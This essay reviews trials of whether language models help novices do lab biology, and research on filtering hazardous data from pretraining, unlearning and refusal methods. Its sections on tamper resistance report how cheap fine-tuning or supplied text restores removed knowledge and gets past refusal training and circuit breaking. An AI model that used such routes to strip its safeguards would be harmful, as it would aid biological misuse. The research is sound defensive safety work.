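The researchers registered their main measure before the trial, and the scientists who checked the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

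| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and models | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no real difference. The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which five people did without models and four did with them.

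Cell culture came closest to a significant difference. A difference this large in the models' favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and testing several tasks made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference. But the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its successful members needed a median of three attempts rather than four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, significantly more succeeded with models (80%) than without (63%). Excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, but the groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12), so it probably caused little bias here. Together, these results make it fairly likely that models helped people grow cells.

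Nine people completed the core sequence, more than one would expect from the success rates for the separate tasks. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to make the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about four people would have managed both. The same people evidently tended to succeed at both, so a series of hard tasks is less of a barrier to the most able novices than average success rates suggest.

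### What "no significant difference" means

There were too few successes to tell whether models made a difference. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

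The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 90% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with models. The first number in the formula allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the second a 10% risk of missing a real effect. From pilot work, the researchers assumed completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula then gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for.

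But the tasks were much harder for novices than Hong and colleagues had assumed. Only 6.6% of those without models completed the sequence. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12.3%. By the same method, detecting such an effect reliably would take about 440 people in each group.

The result is much better evidence against a large effect. The confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to about 7 points higher. Forecasters had expected 27% of the group with models to finish, or about 21 people. Only four did, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain that shortfall.

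Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read one another's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Active Site measured whether people with almost no experience could finish three separate tasks in 156 hours in a stocked laboratory. Someone with a real project would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials, connect the stages and do harder cloning than the trial's simplified version. But they could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. The completion rate of about 6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus, which could be higher or lower.

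### Further along, but not finished

A count of finished tasks leaves out people who nearly finished, so the researchers divided every task except micropipetting into steps, 22 in all, and recorded how far each person got. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step of cloning, which required two error-free plasmids.

This is weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over. Some of the early steps also involved little more than starting the task or requesting materials. The researchers' statistical analysis avoids the first problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that people with models tended to get further.

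They also combined results from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. In outline, their analysis assumes that

log[p / (1 − p)] = aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼMᵢ,

where p is the probability that person i succeeds at task j. Here aⱼ reflects how easy the task is and sᵢ how able the person is. Mᵢ is 1 for people with models and 0 for everyone else, so bⱼ is the effect of models on that task. The analysis treats the five effects as similar but not identical, which means that tasks with many successes help to estimate the effects on tasks with few.

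According to this analysis, models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that they help is about 86%. If the central estimate is right, a novice with a 10% chance of success would have about a 14% chance with a model.

For the core sequence, the same analysis gives 1.32, although fewer people with models completed it. The estimate is above one because the analysis also uses results from tasks such as cell culture, where the group with models did better. This is reasonable if models help with all laboratory tasks in roughly the same way, but the combined figure could mislead if they help people grow cells and not assemble DNA. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a measure registered in advance.

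### Chatbots and videos

In exit surveys, both groups cited YouTube as helpful more often than any single language model. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because people in the group with models could choose among three companies' products, so their answers were split among them. They also spent more time with language models than with any one website. And people tend to overestimate what they have learned from videos, as the experiments on juggling and dart throwing showed.

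Still, the preference makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone holds a flask or what healthy cells look like. People who searched YouTube more did somewhat better at cell culture, but the link was not statistically significant, and more motivated participants may have searched more.

Between the second week and the last, people without language models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that they were helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users' disappointment was probably with the models rather than with the work in general. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

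The participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but the text each exchanged with the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens. About 40% never uploaded an image, so they missed one of the models' most useful abilities for troubleshooting. Neither heavier use nor more images clearly predicted success at cell culture, but this is only weak evidence that use doesn't matter, because people who were stuck probably asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

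Luca Righetti, another senior author, wrote about the trial for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. He notes that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. A low score could therefore mean that the models lacked the information, or that novices failed to get it from them. Records of what people asked and did can help separate these explanations.

### The step done on a computer

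In the cloning task, participants first had to decide which of the supplied DNA fragments to join, and how, to make the required plasmids. They could do this part entirely on a computer, by comparing DNA sequences. One might expect a language model to help more with this part than with the hands-on lab work.

According to the original analysis, 60 people in the group with models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to come from the hands-on work.

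*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes this account. The researchers read participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and that some of these people then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. They therefore classified each participant by what that person used in their last attempt.

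| Stage of the cloning task | People in the group with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More people went wrong in choosing fragments than at any other stage. Of the 77 people in the group, 12 succeeded (16%), but the success rate was 41% among the 29 whose final attempt could have worked. The higher rate suggests that the hands-on part was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice in the conversations.

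But 41% may overstate novices' skill at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as this. People who chose the right fragments may have been more careful or more able than those who didn't, and so more likely to succeed at the next stage too.

Suppose, for example, that half of the 60 people were careful. Of these 30, 24 made both choices correctly, and 11 of the 24 succeeded. Of the other 30, five made both choices correctly, and one of the five succeeded. The totals match the real ones, in which 29 people made both choices correctly and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. But if someone had handed all 60 the right fragments and method, and each group had succeeded at the same rate as its members who chose correctly, only about 20 of the 60 (33%) would have succeeded.

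The figure could also be too low. Someone who found the right combination in the last week may have had time for only one attempt at the hands-on work, and might have succeeded with another month.

If correct advice had led all 60 people to make the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, the success rate for the whole group would have been about 32%. With the careful and less careful people in the example, it would have been about 26%. Both rates are well above the 18% for people who had only the internet, but people in that group presumably chose wrong fragments too. To find out whether the models' bad advice left people worse off than searching for themselves, researchers would need to know how many people in each group chose wrong fragments.

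Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, at least in cloning, but it shows only that the advice has improved, not what novices would do with it. Better advice would bring more people to the hands-on stage, where more than half of those who had made the right choices still did not succeed.

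### What people had expected

While planning the trial, the researchers used pilot work to estimate how many people would succeed at each core task. They expected models to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the results were close to the reverse.

| Task | Expected without models | Expected with models | Actual without models | Actual with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
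| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |

Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, who shows them how to keep cells free of contamination and how to tell by eye whether they are healthy. More than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture without a mentor. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although their planning figure was 53%. Perhaps they were thinking of the common view among biologists that such skills depend on personal teaching.

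Part of the explanation is probably that novices could practise. They had eight weeks, free materials and as many attempts as they wanted, and they could see from a count of living cells whether each attempt had worked. Few people who followed written instructions in earlier cases had all of these advantages. The result counts against the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge always keeps untrained people from doing delicate work. Everyone in the trial worked alone on separate tasks, so the result is much weaker evidence about the knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises, which belongs to teams that develop a whole process together.

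Cloning went wrong for a different reason. Choosing fragments requires explicit knowledge, all of which a good enough model could have supplied. The mid-2025 models scored well on written biology tests, but a novice had to give them the right sequences, ask the right question and notice a wrong answer. The test scores were therefore a poor guide to which tasks the models would help with.

Other people's predictions were also too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people who forecast the results before seeing them. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

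| Who answered | Core sequence without models | Core sequence with models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, even for people without models. They may have found it hard to remember what beginners don't know. But only 17 virologists took part, so their median is not very reliable.

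Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimates unchanged. That seems reasonable, since a trial of novices doesn't cover trained people or laboratory accidents. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the group with models and 5% of the other group succeeded, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

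### Other laboratory studies

Before Active Site published its results in February 2026, researchers had reported only small or short studies of novices at the bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless marker molecule, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results favoured the group with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few people it could hardly have been. If each group had five people, even four successes with the model against one without would have given a P value of about 0.10.

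The UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with a model as with only the internet. It also reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", and that models helped more with troubleshooting experiments than experts with doctorates did.

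These findings need not conflict with Active Site's. A feasible protocol is a written document, and Active Site's participants also got further with the work that comes before the bench. The claim about hard laboratory tasks would be easier to interpret with a figure for novices without a model, since 55% of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at cell culture.

AI developers have published little about novices doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues list an Anthropic study among those that were very small or short. The trials in which biologists with doctorates used Anthropic's models tested written protocols rather than laboratory work. OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks did not test beginners, because Ginkgo's staff ran the laboratory. Reshma Shetty, a Ginkgo co-founder, told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people had also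 chosen the scientific question.

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models is public. The models that Active Site tested are well over a year old, and developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected about 7% of a group with models to complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters made them before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis showed how often the cloning task had failed at a step that newer models handle better.

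Time is a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than money. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than his figure of $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench test of biological knowledge. But the trial took four people more than a year, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to check whether scores on quicker written tests predict what people can do. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so it would be well placed to run such trials, though it has not yet published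 one.

Even a larger trial of novices would leave out people with some laboratory training, who may gain more from a model. Righetti thinks studies of expert teams are feasible but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when they try something new than when a novice follows an established procedure.

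## Does removing text from training remove the ability?

The novices in these trials used models presumably trained on much of the published virology literature. Data filtering removes chosen material from a model's training text before training starts. If it works, the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so even clever prompts can't extract it. Developers also train finished models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, but both leave the knowledge in the model. That remaining knowledge matters most in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the blocking programs.

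### How a filter works

Filtering usually goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers define the topic by collecting examples of documents that belong to it, and of documents on nearby subjects that don't.
2. A cheap program screens every document, for instance by looking for words from a list. It has to be cheap because a training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents.
3. Documents that the program flags go to a classifier, a small model that has learned from the examples and estimates how likely each document is to be on the topic. The researchers remove those that score above a threshold.
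4. They train a model on the remaining text, and ideally a second model on the unfiltered text for comparison.
5. They test both models on the removed topic, on neighbouring subjects and on general ability.

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 2,000 dangerous ones. The word list flags 1,960 of these, along with 78,000 harmless documents such as news reports about a flu season.

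| Invented example | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Share of removed documents that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 40 | 78,000 | 2.5% |
| Word list, then a strict classifier | 100 | 18,000 | 9.5% |
| Word list, then a lenient classifier | 500 | 1,500 | 50% |

The last column is called precision. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches, which is 98%, 95% and 75% in the three rows. Precision tends to be low for a rare topic, even if the filter is good, because there are so many harmless documents it can wrongly flag.

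How much the missed documents matter depends on how many a model needs. If n documents state a fact and the filter misses each with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a filter misses each document independently, the chance that at least one of 20 documents containing a fact gets through is 33% for the word list alone and 99.7% with the lenient classifier. But one document may not be enough for a model to learn to use the fact. On average, 0.4 of the 20 documents would get past the word list and five would get past the lenient classifier. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, small models could generally use a fact that appeared in training in five differently worded versions, but usually not one that appeared in a single version. So a filter can miss some documents and still work, especially for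 facts that few documents mention. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because if a filter misses one document because it is in another language or uses unusual terms, it will probably miss others like it.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out all five steps and published the details in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

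They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, to test "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is close to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself. They did not test knowledge of weapons directly.

A larger language model extracted 6,178 terms from papers on the topic, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In a test, this caught 98% of the documents on the topic, but only 44% of the flagged documents were on the topic. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures as a sign that labeling documents accurately at scale is hard. Precision on real web text was probably much lower than 44%, because more than a third of the test documents were on the topic. The word list alone removed 8.42% of the main collection. Adding the classifier, and removing only documents it scored as more than 50% likely to be on the topic, reduced this to 0.94%.

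Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter increased training compute by only 0.83%. The table shows the models' scores. The first kind of proxy question listed four possible answers. The second kind never showed the answers together, and the researchers checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either kind.

| Filter | Proxy questions, answers shown | Proxy questions, answers not shown | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Average of four general tests |
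|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Word list, with the classifier only for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about chance when they could not see the answer choices. When they could see the choices, filtering removed about half of their advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from good guesswork, since someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but this may not have removed every clue. The filtered models probably didn't score lower just because they were bad at multiple-choice tests, since extra practice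 with the format raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each.

General ability hardly changed, although filtering with the word list alone lowered the MMLU score by almost two points. But the unfiltered model was not very capable on the topic to begin with. To save money for more experiments, the researchers had trained it only until it scored 50% on the full WMDP-Bio. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a filter would reduce a much more capable model's score to chance.

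The researchers then tested tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the models on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

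The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models read in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one such run would cost about $50 in computing.

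O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to retrain on would be the greater obstacle. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to make. That seems right for scattered or unpublished knowledge, but it is less reassuring for published science, since the proxy papers came from a public database and much of the money presumably paid experts to write questions.

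### Text that arrives after training

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the abstract was in their context. This is expected, because filtering only affects what the parameters store.

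Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a topic, did keep models from using the abstracts. It worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

The researchers are partly right that a model that only repeats a document adds little for someone who could find and read it. But the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did much better on biology questions with models than with web search. Those models may have stored the relevant knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from that and how much from their ability to find and explain things. If it was mostly the latter, a filtered model with a search tool might help a novice nearly as much. A trial that gave novices such a model would test this much better than the multiple-choice scores do.

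The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Researchers who removed toxic text, for example, found that their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with dangerous biology, and only a few documents contain them, whereas it needs no particular facts to be rude.

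### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers first tried to remove knowledge from models that already had it, which is called unlearning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to make text on the unwanted topic less probable. Researchers usually add some normal training on other text to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

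In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced a method called RMU along with the WMDP questions. It works on the model's internal state h, the long list of numbers that the model computes partway through processing a text. In outline, it reduces

‖h(unwanted text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²,

where u is a random direction, c and α are constants, and h₀ is the state of the original model. The first term pushes the model towards meaningless states when it reads about the unwanted topic. The second keeps everything else as it was.

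Models trained to unlearn a topic often do badly on questions about it, but a little further training usually restores their scores. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation by Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically puts a "wrapper" around an ability without changing the ability much, so retraining only has to remove the wrapper.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* supports this. The researchers trained models further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the removed topic. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not improve. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the biology, so those models must still have had it. The filtered models' lack of improvement is better evidence that filtering prevents learning than a low test score alone, because a model that still has the knowledge could also score low.

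### Filtering smaller pieces of text

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous. It can also leave dangerous sentences in documents that look harmless overall. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tested filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, especially biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens.

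They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them using a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀,

where C is the computing they used to train the filtered model and C₀ is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed documents and more than 7,000 when they replaced tokens.

A 7,000-fold difference in computing can correspond to only a moderate difference in medical ability, because prediction improves slowly as computing increases. For example, if prediction error were proportional to C to the power of −0.05, where C is the amount of computing, using 7,000 times less computing would raise the error by about 56%.

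More direct tests also showed a large effect. Filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models answered open-ended health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in subjects further from medicine did not noticeably change.

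Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because larger models might have been better at making up for missing text. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in its context.

Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the researchers' labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few more errors. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some general ability.

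The researchers also measured how much medical text each model needed to predict as well as the unfiltered model. A model trained with medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as much as one that had been through RMU, but a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. So removing documents had a much smaller advantage over unlearning here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differed in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure of recovery, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Filtering therefore can't be assumed to be "ten times more durable" in general.

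### Training against the removed text

A filtered model can still pick up some of a topic from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to prevent this by using the removed documents in training. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on a selection of those documents, which pushed the model away from medicine while it learned general knowledge.

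The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took before each model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

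At the largest model size, DETER needed about 20 times as much retraining text as document filtering. The advantage grew with each increase in model size. However, Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

But 2.09 million tokens is only perhaps 15 books' worth of text, and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. Every method in the table failed within the amount of retraining that the researchers tested. The factor of 20 also depends on the measure. On medical questions, models with token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the retraining. I expect someone who wanted to misuse a model would care more about its answers than about how well it predicts journal articles.

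Suppression damaged biology somewhat, and more than document filtering alone did at every model size. Compared with token filtering, it did more damage in the two smallest models, about the same in the third and less in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not test any hazardous subject. They describe the aim as making knowledge harder to recover rather than impossible.

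### Keeping the knowledge but marking it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that removal is the wrong aim for subjects in which dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. In their view, a model has to understand a dangerous question to refuse it without also refusing harmless ones. Their method, Token Inoculation, has three parts:

1. They take a finished model and continue its pretraining on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each sentence that an automatic score rates as hazardous.
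2. They fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent.
3. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker to the public, so the model refuses by default.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model can score below the 25% it would get by guessing.

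| Treatment | Correct on proxy biology questions | Correct on general, biology and virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Training to refuse, without the marker | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

In a second test, the model had to write its own answers. With Token Inoculation, it refused 88% of the proxy questions, but it also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% after refusal training alone. The model trained with RMU almost never refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but at least one of three automatic judges flagged practical detail in about 14% of its answers as hazardous, compared with about 7% for Token Inoculation.

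Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models that ended up knowing more about the topic tended to refuse more selectively, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 models).

This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford, who found that token filtering made refusal easier to teach. After the same refusal training, their model with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But it only had to recognise medicine as a subject it knew little about. Filtered models did badly when tested on telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may therefore help a model refuse a whole subject, but a developer who wants to refuse only a small part of virology may need a model that can tell that part from the rest.

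Token Inoculation does not protect an open-weight model, because the knowledge is still in the parameters and whoever downloads the model controls the marker. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed the method for models that a company runs on its own computers. They compared it only with refusal training and unlearning, not with a model trained on filtered text.

Another approach lets a model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that this can work even if the developer has labelled only half of the harmful examples, because the unlabelled ones tend to affect the same parameters. This would be a considerable advantage over filtering, which leaves every document it misses in the training data.

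### Could a model work out what was removed?

Filtering out statements of a fact leaves related text from which a model may still infer it. GPT-3.5 could use distances to other cities to identify a city that no document named. A capable model might similarly work out a dangerous procedure from permitted textbooks and papers.

Filtered language models scored much lower on the removed topics, although they had read plenty of related science, and further training on encyclopedia articles did not help. This is some evidence against the idea that models can reconstruct removed knowledge from related text. But these models were small and mostly had to answer without reasoning first. Current leading models can reason at length before answering, so the results may be a poor guide to what they could reconstruct.

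Models can also learn from very small amounts of text that remain after filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, acquired some basic French from short French phrases in otherwise English documents. A model can therefore gain an ability from documents that a filter would classify as being about something else, although GPT-2 did see some French and was not inferring it from permitted knowledge alone.

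The closest evidence I found comes from protein language models, which are trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and the models learn to predict missing letters. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them on data without any viral proteins. The models trained on filtered data were worse at predicting viral proteins but about the same on others, and the effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

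When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the model's performance fell mostly on those families. They conclude that a model needs data from a particular family to predict that family's proteins well, and that data from other families cannot easily replace it.

They also tested what a model could gain from permitted data. They fine-tuned the largest model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, then had it predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the real measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap between this model and the unfiltered one. On a second set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

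Permitted science restored part of the filtered model's lost ability. But it also helped the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Much of the improvement may have come from learning the task of predicting mutations rather than from reconstructing what the model had missed about viruses. Each model was trained only once, and one viral family accounted for most of the loss from filtering, so these figures may not hold for other models or viruses.

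Access to the removed proteins made recovery much easier. Further training on them restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Most of the relevant data in this field is public.

Whether a language model could work out removed knowledge probably depends on what was removed. It may be able to derive the answer to a design problem from general principles, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did on paper. But much of practical biology consists of details that people discovered by trying things. The model may not be able to infer these details from the remaining text, as with the cell numbers missing from the cancer papers, and it or its user would then have to find them by experiment.

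For the same reason, filtering may be less useful against hacking than against biological weapons. A model that can program can try things in software quickly and cheaply, and the GPT-6 Astra models navigated an unfamiliar network without internet access. A developer could hardly remove the ability to program without making the model much less useful.

Rathi and Radford make a good argument that filtering would still help even if models could rederive the missing knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about the dangerous topic, which would give monitoring programs much more to detect. This would help a company that runs its own model, but not one that has published the parameters.

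A direct test would give a capable filtered model permitted textbooks and plenty of time to reason, then compare its answers with those of an unfiltered copy. Cost is a serious obstacle, since even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* were pretrained under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### What developers say they do

Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. *Beyond Data Filtering* says the practice is becoming more common and cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Some developers of biological models have gone further. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for two open-weight models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large groups of viruses or their proteins.

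Developers' statements about filtering harmful material are hard to evaluate. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements from several leading developers, and none gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked that the filter had worked. Without a copy of the model trained on unfiltered data, outsiders can't tell whether it does badly on dangerous questions because of filtering or because of later training.

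"Filtering" can also mean removing material unrelated to weapons. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, says it removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the training text for its Beam model, and that it will add filters for individual harms in future. This is one company's account, but it shows that a developer that says it filters its data may not have removed dangerous biology.

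All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared beat the median expert on the test about human pathogens. Either their developers did not filter out this material, their filters missed enough of it for the models to learn it, or the models worked it out from what was left. The first explanation seems the most likely to me, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

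## Who should decide what text systems learn from, and what does restriction cost?

A developer who filters training text has to decide what counts as dangerous. This is hard partly because a passage that warns of a danger often also explains how to cause it.

Fire services tell people whose cooking oil catches fire to turn off the heat if they safely can, cover the pan, and never pour water on it. Water sinks under the oil, boils immediately and throws burning oil out of the pan. This explanation helps cooks, but a malicious person could use it to make a small fire much worse.

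Suppose a developer who is worried about arson removes every document explaining that water spreads a grease fire. If a cook then asks the model whether to throw water on a pan of burning oil, it may well answer yes, because its training data still contains thousands of statements that water puts out fires.

If the developer kept the rule ("never use water") but deleted the explanation, the guest would still get the same idea, and the cook might not realise that a dripping towel is dangerous too. Similarly, a cook who doesn't know why cassava needs several days of processing can't tell which steps are safe to skip. Letting the model look things up would help only if it searched, and a model that is already confident about water is unlikely to search.

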